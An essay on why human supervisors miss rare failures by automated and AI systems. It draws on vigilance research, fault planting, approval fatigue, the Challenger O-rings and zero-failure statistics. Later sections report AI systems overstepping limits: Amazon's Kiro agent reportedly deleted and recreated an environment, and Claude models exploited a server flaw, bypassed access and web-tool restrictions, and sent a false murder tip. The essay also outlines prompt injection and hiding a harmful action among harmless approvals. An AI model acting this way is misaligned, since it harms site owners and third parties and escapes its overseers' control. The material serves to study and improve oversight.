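A visible failure often makes people start checking again. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it". How long the closer checking lasts matters because the next failure may be many tasks away. If a supervisor is careful for five tasks after a failure, and the system fails once in 200 tasks, there is only about a 2.5 percent chance that another failure will occur during those five.

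### A visible failure, then a silent one

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants each did six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a silent defect in another and visibly failed its tests in a third. The instructions warned that the tests covered only basic functions. The order varied between participants, so some met the silent defect straight after the visible failure, while others had a task with correct code in between.

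Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of the 11 that came after a failure followed by a correct task. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for how hard each defect was to find. A single success seems to have been enough to make people relax again, but only six people did those 11 tasks, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

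Overall, participants fixed 39 percent of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round and 40 percent of those that came after it. If the failure had made people careful for a while, their rate should have returned to about 39 percent once the effect wore off, but it fell to 9 percent (1 in 11). That drop is probably at least partly chance. With so few tasks, the difference between 50 and 39 percent is also too small to establish that the failure helped at all.

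The before-and-after comparison is also flawed, because about half of the "before" tasks came after a visible failure. Each person did the three kinds of task in the same order in both rounds, so everyone had already seen a visible failure by the second round.

A larger change came between the rounds, when the researchers showed participants the results of their first three solutions. Participants then fixed 51 percent of silent defects (18 of 35), up from 28 percent (10 of 36). One participant, who had failed a task they thought had gone well, suspected "a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly from then on. Learning about a silent failure may do more good than seeing a visible one, which can teach people to wait for the next alarm, as the officers of the Royal Majesty seem to have done. But all the participants saw their results, so the improvement could also have come from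 practice.

In both rounds, participants went beyond the required tests in about nine tasks out of ten, but their checks were better in the second round. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. In 5 of the 35 tasks where participants produced evidence of the defect, they did not recognise it.

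Participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether the code was right. For 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code was right at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence barely changed after they had seen their first results, from 4.17 to 4.09.

### Closer checking that lasted longer

Other experiments suggest that the effect of a failure can last much longer. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students use a diagnostic aid in a simulated spacecraft, as in the life-support experiments by Bahner and Manzey. For half the students, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. All the students then saw either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, followed by a wrong one.

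The early failure lowered students' trust, which took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Over those 20 diagnoses, students who had seen the failure checked more closely, opening 97.4 percent of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, compared with 92.0 percent for the others. This gap did not shrink significantly as trust recovered.

At the end, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an early failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on behaviour than on trust. But nearly all of this difference comes from the students who had seen only five correct diagnoses. In that group, none of the 22 who had seen a failure accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. Among students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses, the figures were 2 of 22 and 3 of 22. The benefit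 may have largely worn off by then, though the numbers are too small to tell.

Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every reading that showed it was wrong. Four of those five could not correctly recall what they had seen. They had kept checking without taking in what they saw, as Bainbridge's operators did with their logs.

The students may have stayed careful for longer than the programmers because their job was more clearly defined. An alarm signaled when to check, they had trained for hours on which readings to open, and the researchers had told them to verify every diagnosis. The programmers had to work out for themselves what might be wrong.

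### Why people miss rare failures even when they are looking

People who keep checking can still miss failures, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment with artificial baggage images, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reduced the share of images containing a target from 50 percent to 1 percent, and the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

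Experts also miss more in their own jobs when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 percent to only about 1 percent, and none of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30 percent of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half the scans showed cancer, and missed 12 percent.

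Most of the missed cancers were visible to someone who expected to find one. Of the 15 that the radiologists missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers in the laboratory, and the other eight were each found by at least one. The radiologists also knew in the laboratory that they were in a study, but one would expect them to try harder with patients they believed were real.

Part of the effect is a sensible response to the odds. Suppose that a faint shadow appears on 40 percent of scans with cancer and 2 percent of scans without. If half of all scans show cancer, about 95 percent of the shadows are cancer, but that falls to about 6 percent if only 0.3 percent of scans show cancer. A radiologist who dismisses more shadows in the clinic will therefore usually be right, although a missed cancer may be serious enough to justify following up every shadow.

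People also tend to give up searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and their attention drifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes most of the misses to this drift. Simply slowing people down does not solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier attempts that failed, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the image they had not yet looked at.

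How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 percent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. A code reviewer who regularly catches an agent's common mistakes could similarly miss a kind that the agent hardly ever makes.

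### Planting faults

If people miss failures because they rarely see any, an organisation can show them more. Many countries require airports to do this with threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The system immediately identifies the threat as artificial and records the share of planted threats that each screener finds. In the European Union, screeners whose share falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

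Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets help people find real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes like an L. A T appeared in 10 percent of the 250 ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a planted T, each followed by feedback, improved detection in the ordinary trials without a significant increase in false alarms. In a later experiment with eye tracking, detection rose from 68 to 76 percent.

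The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. When people had to look for both a T and an O, but the researchers planted only one kind, people became no better at finding the other. Eye tracking suggests this was because planted targets made people look first at similar shapes, but did not make them inspect more of the display. Planting one kind of fault in an AI agent's work may therefore do little to help people find other kinds, including those that nobody has thought of and so cannot plant.

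The experiments also needed many planted targets. In the first, planting raised the share of trials with a target from 10 to 25 percent. For a system that fails once in 200 tasks, reaching even a 10 percent share of faulty tasks would mean planting about 21 faults for every 200 real tasks. Reviewers would have to spend time on every one, and someone would have to keep them all out of the finished work. Becker and colleagues conclude that planted targets work more by making targets seem more common than by providing feedback. A few planted faults a year would therefore probably not keep reviewers alert.

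Earlier results are mixed. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also caused more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image. An organisation that can afford a second reviewer may therefore not improve detection by planting faults instead, although planted faults would let it measure how many its reviewer catches.

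### Measuring the catch rate

That measurement may be the best reason to plant faults. A supervisor's record includes the failures they caught but not the ones they missed. If a supervisor finds 35 of 50 planted faults, their catch rate is 70 percent. If they have also found 14 real failures, the system has probably produced about 20 (14 divided by 0.7), which means they missed about six.

Small samples give only rough estimates of catch rates. Finding 35 of 50 faults is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 56 and 81 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Evans and colleagues could estimate a rate for the whole group of radiologists, but each radiologist saw only about eight of the planted scans, half of them without cancer. A reviewer who finds seven of eight faults could have a true catch rate as low as about half. An organisation will usually have to combine results from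 many reviewers, or wait a long time before it can judge any one of them.

Planting faults to improve people's attention also makes it harder to measure their usual attention. Evans and colleagues planted their cases slowly and secretly so that the radiologists would read them as they read everything else. An organisation that plants enough faults to keep people alert is measuring how well they do when faults are common. The detection rate it finds is accurate while the planting continues, but will probably be too high once it stops.

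Planted faults can also mislead if they are easier to recognise than real ones. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 airport screeners to rate 600 planted threat images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed something no attacker would do, such as leaving a gun on top of a small purse. They found such problems in 65 percent of the images where the threat was added to loose items in a tray, but in only 8 percent of those where it was added to a bag.

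Screeners at that airport found 88 percent of the planted threats on average. They may find a smaller share of real ones, since they could learn to look for flaws in the artificial images instead of for weapons, much as the Tesla drivers learned to answer a reminder without watching the road. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 95 percent among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different settings, so the artificial images may not explain the gap, but it is a reason not to treat the score on planted threats as the catch rate for real ones.

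Suppose reviewers catch 88 percent of planted faults but only half of the real ones. If they have found 14 real failures, an estimate based on the planted faults would be about 16 in total, when the true number is closer to 28. Reusing real failures that someone found later can make the planted faults more realistic, as Evans and colleagues did with some scans that radiologists had originally passed as normal. This still leaves out failures that nobody has found.

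In software, a company could test its staff without risk by planting approval prompts that look dangerous but do nothing, as Anthropic did with its testers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose planting errors in agents' output and treating a missed one as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a change of task or more training. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people can learn to satisfy a measure of attention once it becomes a target.

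### Letting people experience failures in training

Training can let people experience their first automation failure before they start the job. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) describe an experiment with 23 students and a similar simulated spacecraft. The researchers warned all the students that the automatic aid could fail. About half also practised with an aid that failed to announce two of ten faults, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that these students knew what they had missed.

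In the test that followed, the aid announced nine faults correctly and then failed to announce the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80 percent missed the tenth fault, compared with 18 percent of those who had experienced such failures in training. The effect of the training lasted through nine successes, although the test took place on the same day as the training. This result also fits the choice experiments, in which people's own experience often outweighed what they had read.

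When the aid failed to announce another fault soon afterwards, the two groups missed it at similar rates, 22 and 18 percent. The untrained students had apparently learned the same lesson from a failure on the job. Training still matters if the first failure could be a disaster, or if failures are so rare that many supervisors never see one.

But the students did not apply this lesson to a different kind of failure. At the end of the test the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of them accepted it, with almost no difference between the groups. The same laboratory had earlier found the reverse pattern. Students who experienced wrong diagnoses in training later verified diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault. In both cases students learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail, just as Becker's students improved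 only at finding the targets they had been shown. A training course for users of AI agents would therefore need separate examples of different failures, such as a destructive command, a false report that work is finished and a security flaw that passes its tests.

Parasuraman and Manzey are more pessimistic, concluding in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from wrongly following automated advice. The spacecraft experiments are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Failure training reduced the problem for the kinds of failure it covered, but the experiments did not test whether the effect lasts for months.

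### Fewer and more informative prompts

Another approach is to give people fewer actions to review so that they can review each one properly. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explores this in a computer model with a simulated reviewer. The reviewer judges perfectly up to a fixed number of requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, until they catch only 20 percent of dangerous actions. A filter scores 125 proposed actions for risk and chooses which to send to the reviewer.

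With a reviewer who tires after 25 requests, sending every action for review let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through. The best setting sent only 64 percent of actions for review and reduced that figure to 42 percent. An attacker could also exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. After 50 harmless actions, the attack succeeded 40 percent of the time against a filter that sent most of them for review, and never against a more selective filter.

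These results depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed, as the paper acknowledges. Nobody has fitted that curve to real reviewers, and the model's reviewer never recovers by taking a break. The model also leaves out the low-prevalence effect, because about two-thirds of its actions needed a human decision. In real work, removing harmless requests would make dangerous ones a larger share of what remains, which could help even reviewers who are not tired.

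A filter's value depends on how many dangerous actions it wrongly lets through. Suppose that seeing fewer prompts kept Anthropic's testers at their early catch rate of about 17 percent, instead of the later 5 percent. A filter would then need to send them only about 30 percent of the dangerous commands (5 divided by 17) for them to catch as many as they do late in a session without it. But Yan's experiment suggests that fewer prompts may not have that effect, and they won't help people who have already decided to say yes.

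Better information might help more. Users of Claude Code reject plans far more often than commands, though this evidence is indirect. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together, which makes it easier to see how they fit. This suits changes that people can undo, but not ones like deleting a database, where a review afterward may come too late. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools point out which requirements the tests did not cover. That would most directly address the mistake their participants made, but they have not tested it.

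### Rotating reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, shifts and moving people between tasks, but their paper does not test these measures. Short shifts are a reasonable idea, since drivers in the Rice and Texas Tech simulator missed more hazards after the first ten minutes. Rotation is less likely to help when people miss failures because they are rare. A new reviewer sees as few failures as the last one did, and the radiologists who missed 30 percent of the planted cancers were doing an ordinary day's work.

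Rotating reviewers could even do harm if it removes the people who remember the last failure. A reviewer who has just missed a silent defect may be the most likely to look for the next, while a replacement who has never missed one has no reason to worry. An organisation can reduce this loss by giving new reviewers examples of past failures and having them practise finding them.

A second reviewer can check the same work as the first instead of replacing them. If each misses 30 percent of failures independently, both will miss only 9 percent. In practice, they will often miss the same difficult ones, and each may rely on the other to look. Becker and colleagues describe one study in which a second searcher reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

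## How organisations relax their rules after repeated success

Supervisors can notice every warning and still fail to prevent a disaster if their organisation decides the warnings are acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She called the process the normalisation of deviance, in which an organisation departs from its own standard, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes the new standard.

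### The O-rings of the space shuttle

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters, letting hot gas escape. Engineers had known for years that gas sometimes damaged these rings. They first found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981.

NASA then relaxed the standard in repeated steps. Engineers examined boosters recovered from the sea and found that gas had eroded an O-ring or leaked past it, neither of which the design allowed for. But the shuttle had returned safely, so engineers and managers worked out why the joint had held and how much more damage it could take, and classified such damage as an acceptable risk. At the next flight review, similar damage no longer counted as a departure from the standard, and only something worse would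 reopen the discussion. Vaughan argued that the managers had not knowingly broken any rules. Each decision followed NASA's procedures and looked reasonable given the one before.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the accident, attacked this reasoning in an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. On a flight about a year earlier, gas had eroded a third of the way through a ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed "a safety factor of three". Feynman replied that a safety factor is meant to allow for unexpected loads and flaws. If a new bridge is built to carry a load without damage and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the design has already failed.

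Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight and joint to joint, so nobody could be confident that it would stop at a third of the radius next time. NASA had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the measurements behind it were twice as high as the formula predicted, so erosion predicted to reach a third of the radius could reach two-thirds. Feynman compared the earlier flights to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next".

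The safe flights were some evidence of safety, but too little to settle the argument inside NASA. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch without losing a crew. The chance of 24 safe flights was 0.99^24, or about 79 percent, if the engineers were right, and almost 100 percent if the managers were. The record was consistent with both estimates, but the damaged rings were direct evidence that something was wrong.

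Feynman found a similar loosening of the rules for the shuttle's main engines, which had nothing to do with the accident. NASA had apparently begun with a rule that two sample engines must each run without failure for twice the operating time being certified. It later applied the rule to separate parts. Then engineers found cracks in the blades of a fuel pump, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. Officials set the limit for these blades at 1,375 seconds, which removed the twofold margin and allowed blades to run for as long as it had taken one to crack.

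Officials also argued that only a broken blade was a failure, and that a cracked one was a maintenance issue. Feynman remarked that "with this definition no engine has yet failed". He accepted that the argument might be correct, since three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with cracked blades and none of the blades had broken. But the engines had no recorded failures partly because officials had changed what counted as a failure.

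### Decisions on paper

NASA's flight readiness reviews recorded the arguments for accepting each risk, and Feynman used those records to trace how the standards had slipped, whereas a driver who gradually stops watching the road makes no decision that anyone else could review. The engineers had found and measured the damage, but NASA drew the wrong conclusion from it. Planting faults or rotating inspectors, which guard against inattention, would therefore have done little to help.

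Written approval can make a relaxed standard harder to challenge. Someone who joins the organisation later sees an approved limit and a list of successful flights, and to challenge the limit they have to argue that several earlier reviews were wrong. A supervisor who skims approval prompts has no paperwork to justify it, and will often admit that they should read them.

### Does the comparison fit AI agents?

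The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a December 2025 post on his blog Embrace The Red. He argues that language models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker is involved. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. Companies still let models take actions with real consequences. This usually goes well, and companies reduce or drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger thinks they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for good security.

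The programmer Simon Willison (2025) discussed the essay in a post also called *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He said it addressed something that had long worried him, and he doubted whether anyone would care about prompt injection until it caused real economic harm that made headlines.

An important difference from Challenger is that NASA had a warning, the eroded O-rings, and explained it away. An agent that is open to prompt injection may work normally until somebody attacks it, so a company that has seen no attack has had no warning to explain away. Its position is closer to that of the supervisors who watch 20 tasks and happen to see no failure.

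NASA also had a design standard to depart from. People expect a language model to make some mistakes, so a single mistake does not show that the design has failed. Unless a company decides in advance which mistakes would make it stop, it has no standard that anyone could trace being relaxed. Vaughan's account fits best where an agent has already done something it should not have, and the company has investigated and carried on as before.

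The lack of a disaster so far would not prove Rehberger wrong either. Suppose the chance of a major attack is 20 percent a year if he is right about the danger and 2 percent if he is wrong. The chance of two years without one would then be 64 percent if he is right and 96 percent if he is wrong. After two such years, someone who started out giving him a 50 percent chance of being right would still give him 40 percent. Attackers may also wait until agents control something worth stealing, which would make those years even weaker evidence against him.

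### Amazon's Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, had a 13-hour interruption to a tool customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) attributed the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. People familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

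Amazon rejected this account. A spokesperson attributed the outage to "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) reports that Amazon also called the involvement of an AI tool "coincidental", and said that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts and that in this case it had broader permissions than the engineers expected.

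The two accounts disagree mainly about blame. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the tools had the same access as a human operator and that AWS did not require a second person to review their changes. After the outage, AWS made peer review mandatory and gave staff more training. Both measures are sensible whether Kiro or an engineer made the original mistake.

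The outage is less clearly an example of normalised deviance. If Kiro had more access than the engineers realised, nobody had weighed that risk and accepted it, as NASA's managers did with the O-rings. The reports also do not establish that AWS had relaxed a rule after earlier successes, since it may never have required peer review for AI tools. One engineer called the outage "entirely foreseeable", but outages often look foreseeable afterwards. The closest parallel with Challenger is an earlier outage that, according to three employees who spoke to the Financial Times, involved another Amazon AI tool. If they were right, Amazon had a warning before December but did not make peer review mandatory at that point.

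### Tesla's decision to remove its safety monitors

Tesla deliberately removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis in Austin. When chief executive Elon Musk announced the first rides without monitors on 22 January 2026, the cars were known to have had nine crashes in six months of 2025, according to TTNews. In February the known total rose to 14, including five crashes from December and January. Tesla probably knew about some of those five when it made the decision. Fortune (2026) put the rate at about one crash every 57,000 miles, using a partly estimated mileage.

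That rate is hard to interpret. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) points out that Tesla blacks out the descriptions in its filings that could show who was at fault. The monitors also presumably prevented some crashes, so the rate might have been higher without them.

Tesla removed monitors more slowly than the announcement suggested. The Drive reported that monitors followed the first empty cars in separate vehicles. In March, Electrek (2026) found that Tesla was running only one car at a time without a monitor, in a small part of the service area, while about 35 others still carried one.

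By August, Tesla had apparently removed the monitors from its Austin robotaxis. A crowdsourced tracker logged 170 rides in 54 cars over two weeks, all without a monitor on board, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. The tracker misses rides that nobody logs, and its creator had spent the summer as an intern with Tesla's robotaxi team. Tesla's staff may still be supervising the cars remotely, but the company does not disclose how often they step in.

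Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents". This figure probably covers only cars without monitors, because the whole fleet had already passed 700,000 miles the previous November. At the earlier rate, there would be six or seven crashes in 380,000 miles, so having none would be substantial evidence that the cars had improved. But the earlier count included every crash Tesla reported to the regulator, and Tesla has not defined "notable", so the new record depends on what counts as a failure, as it did with the cracked turbine blades.

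In August, a passenger filmed a Tesla with no safety monitor driving through a row of plastic posts that had stood there since at least February 2024. A remote operator may have approved the manoeuvre. If Tesla had announced beforehand what crash rate would justify removing the monitors, outsiders could judge whether the cars had met that standard or the company had lowered it.

### Reasons other than safety

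Tesla had reasons to remove the monitors regardless of how safe the cars were. Paying a monitor cancels the savings from not paying a driver. Musk had also said repeatedly in 2025 that rides without monitors would begin before the end of the year, so the company was already late. TTNews reported that Tesla's shares rose by as much as 4 percent after the announcement, while Uber's and Lyft's fell by more than 3 percent before partly recovering. Tesla was also far behind its rival Waymo, whose cars had driven about 220 million miles by August without anyone supervising from inside.

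The wish to move faster can lead organisations to reduce supervision as much as the wish to save on wages. Before the fatal crash in Tempe, Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which let it run more cars. According to the Financial Times, Amazon had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking whether they did. Such a target encourages developers to use the tools but not to check the results. Kashif Nazir, a software architect at Cloudhouse, told LeadDev that teams are under pressure to adopt new agents quickly, and that these are getting permissions "no one properly thought through".

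Feynman noticed that NASA had a practical reason to keep its limit on turbine blades high. Challenger's last flight would bring one of its engines very close to that limit, so a stricter rule would have meant replacing parts or delaying the launch.

Because of these pressures, an organisation's decision to withdraw supervision is weak evidence that supervision has become unnecessary. A company that would save money by removing a check may remove it because of a track record that would not persuade anyone with nothing to gain. Its managers may do this honestly, because people tend to question evidence less when it supports what they already want to do.

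### Anthropic restores a restriction

Organisations sometimes tighten their rules again. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions its Claude models took on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form it should not have. It also got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies.

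Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic then cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. The company will keep access off until it is confident it can control its agents, according to Sizov (2026) in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*.

Anthropic called the impact of the actions minimal and considered them much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September. It still treated a nearly harmless departure from the rules as a warning, as Feynman thought NASA should have treated the eroded rings. The more serious incidents probably made this easier, since Anthropic had already begun to tighten its controls. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic check that blocks a model's attempts to break out of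 a test environment and alerts a person. Switching off web access during tests is also much cheaper than grounding a space shuttle or putting a paid monitor back in every taxi.

The new restriction covers only evaluations, although Anthropic's report also concerns ordinary internal use. Sizov reports that Anthropic began reviewing its models' activity in July and found the problems in that review. They included a false murder tip that a model sent to the Philadelphia police.

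## What a record without failures proves

The space shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger's last launch could not settle NASA's internal disagreement about the risk. By the usual statistical standard, they ruled out only a risk above about 12 percent per flight, which is far higher than even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. The same calculation applies to any record without failures, including the first 20 tasks an AI agent completes for a supervisor.

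### The zero-failure bound

Call the failure rate e, and assume that it is the same for every task and that tasks are independent, which is often untrue of real work. One task goes well with probability 1 − e, so N tasks in a row go well with probability (1 − e)^N. If a high failure rate would make a clean record very unlikely, someone who has seen a clean record can reasonably reject that rate. By convention, statisticians reject rates that would produce the record less than 5 percent of the time. The rate on the borderline is the upper bound, the highest failure rate that the record cannot rule out at 95 percent confidence. To find it, set the probability to 0.05 and solve for e:

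(1 − e)^N = 0.05, so e = 1 − 0.05^(1/N)

For ten tasks without a failure, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.741, so e is about 0.259. After ten successes, a supervisor still can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on a quarter of its tasks.

For longer records, the bound is roughly 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − e is close to −e when e is small.

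| Clean tasks | Upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 5.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 598 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Testers can also use the formula to plan a test. *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers* (Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that estimates the age of customers buying restricted goods at self-service tills. The software would need to classify about 600 under-age faces without a mistake for testers to conclude, with 95 percent confidence, that it mistakes fewer than 0.5 percent of under-age customers for adults. For 0.2 percent, it would need to classify about 1,500.

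A system that meets the standard can still fail such a test, so a failed test doesn't show that the system falls short. Suppose a manager wants to rule out a failure rate of 0.5 percent and asks for 598 tasks without a failure. A system that fails once in 2,000 tasks fails a tenth as often as that, but it still has about a 26 percent chance of failing the test.

### What 95 percent confidence means

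In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) define 95 percent confidence in the bound to mean that if the failure rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures. The formula does not give the probability that the true failure rate is below the bound, although Ivrissimtzis and colleagues describe confidence as a lower limit on the probability that a claim about reliability is correct.

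The difference matters when most systems are bad. Suppose a company tests 1,000 agents on 59 tasks each, and 950 of them have a 5 percent failure rate while the other 50 never fail. All 50 perfect agents finish with a clean record, but so do about 46 of the others, by luck. Nearly half the agents that passed have the failure rate that the test was supposed to rule out.

A best guess at the failure rate is lower than the upper bound. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for making one. If someone starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible, then after N clean tasks they should put the chance that the next one fails at 1/(N + 2). This is the same as adding two imaginary tasks to the record, one success and one failure. After ten clean tasks, the rule gives 1/12, or 8.3 percent. The upper bound of 25.9 percent is the highest failure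 rate at which ten clean tasks would not be surprising.

Laplace's starting point describes most products poorly, since it implies a 50 percent chance of failure on the first task. For a system that fails once in 200 tasks, the rule would still give 4.5 percent after 20 clean tasks, nine times too high. But someone who accepts that starting point can treat the confidence level as the probability that the true failure rate is below the bound. Zhao and colleagues found that this approach requires almost the same amount of testing as the standard method, with a difference of one mile in their example.

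The calculation also assumes that nobody adjusts the system to fit the test. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues set their software's age threshold after seeing the results, just high enough to catch every under-age face, and they acknowledge that this can make a system look more reliable than it is. Similarly, a developer might run an agent on 299 tasks, fix whatever goes wrong and run the same tasks again. A second run without failures does not rule out a 1 percent failure rate on new tasks, because the developer has fitted the agent to the old ones.

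Silent failures weaken the bound, and the effect is easy to calculate if the catch rate is known. If supervisors detect only half the failures, a system that fails on 2 percent of tasks will appear to fail on 1 percent. A record of 299 apparently clean tasks then rules out only failure rates above 2 percent.

### One action and a thousand

A failure rate of 0.5 percent may seem acceptable to someone approving a single action. But the chance of at least one failure is 4.9 percent over 10 actions, 39 percent over 100, and about 99.3 percent (1 − 0.995^1000) over 1,000. A person who makes 1,000 approvals is therefore almost certain to let a failure through, even if each approval looks reasonable.

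To keep the chance of any failure in 1,000 actions down to 5 percent, the failure rate can be no higher than about 1 in 19,500. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 58,400 clean actions. Treating each batch of 1,000 actions as one task gives about the same answer, because ruling out a 5 percent failure rate takes 59 clean tasks. By this standard, the record has to be nearly 60 times as long as the unsupervised work it is meant to justify.

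Laplace's rule gives a similar reason for caution. After N clean tasks, it puts the chance that the next M will all be clean at (N + 1)/(N + M + 1). The chance of repeating a clean record is therefore only about even, however long the record is. After 20 clean tasks, for example, the chance of another 20 is 21/41, or 51 percent.

### When the record contains a failure

One failure does not make a record worthless, but it raises the upper bound. The calculation now has to include the probability of exactly one failure as well as the probability of none:

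(1 − e)^N + N × e × (1 − e)^(N − 1) = 0.05

When a long record of N tasks contains one failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.74/N, compared with 3/N for a record without failures. One failure in 299 tasks therefore raises the bound from 1.0 to 1.6 percent. To rule out a failure rate above 1 percent at the same confidence level, a supervisor who has seen one failure needs 473 tasks instead of 299.

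Extending the test to a total of 473 tasks after a failure gives a bad system a second chance to pass. A system that fails on exactly 1 percent of tasks has a 5 percent chance of passing the first test, and about a 2.6 percent chance of failing once and then passing the extended one. Its overall chance of passing is 7.6 percent, so the test no longer gives 95 percent confidence. Testers can avoid this by deciding beforehand how many tasks to run and how many failures to allow.

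A long record with failures can also be better evidence of safety than a short one without any. The 100 supervisors described earlier each watched 20 tasks by a system that fails once in 200. Those who saw no failure can rule out only failure rates above 13.9 percent. If all 100 pool their observations, they will have 2,000 tasks with about ten failures, and can rule out rates above about 0.85 percent, a limit about 16 times lower.

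### Failures that are rare and severe

Supervision matters most for failures that are severe and rare, and a short record provides almost no evidence about them. Tesla reported more than 380,000 miles without a "notable" incident. Even a fleet 100 times as deadly as the average American driver would have about a two-in-three chance of covering that distance without killing anyone.

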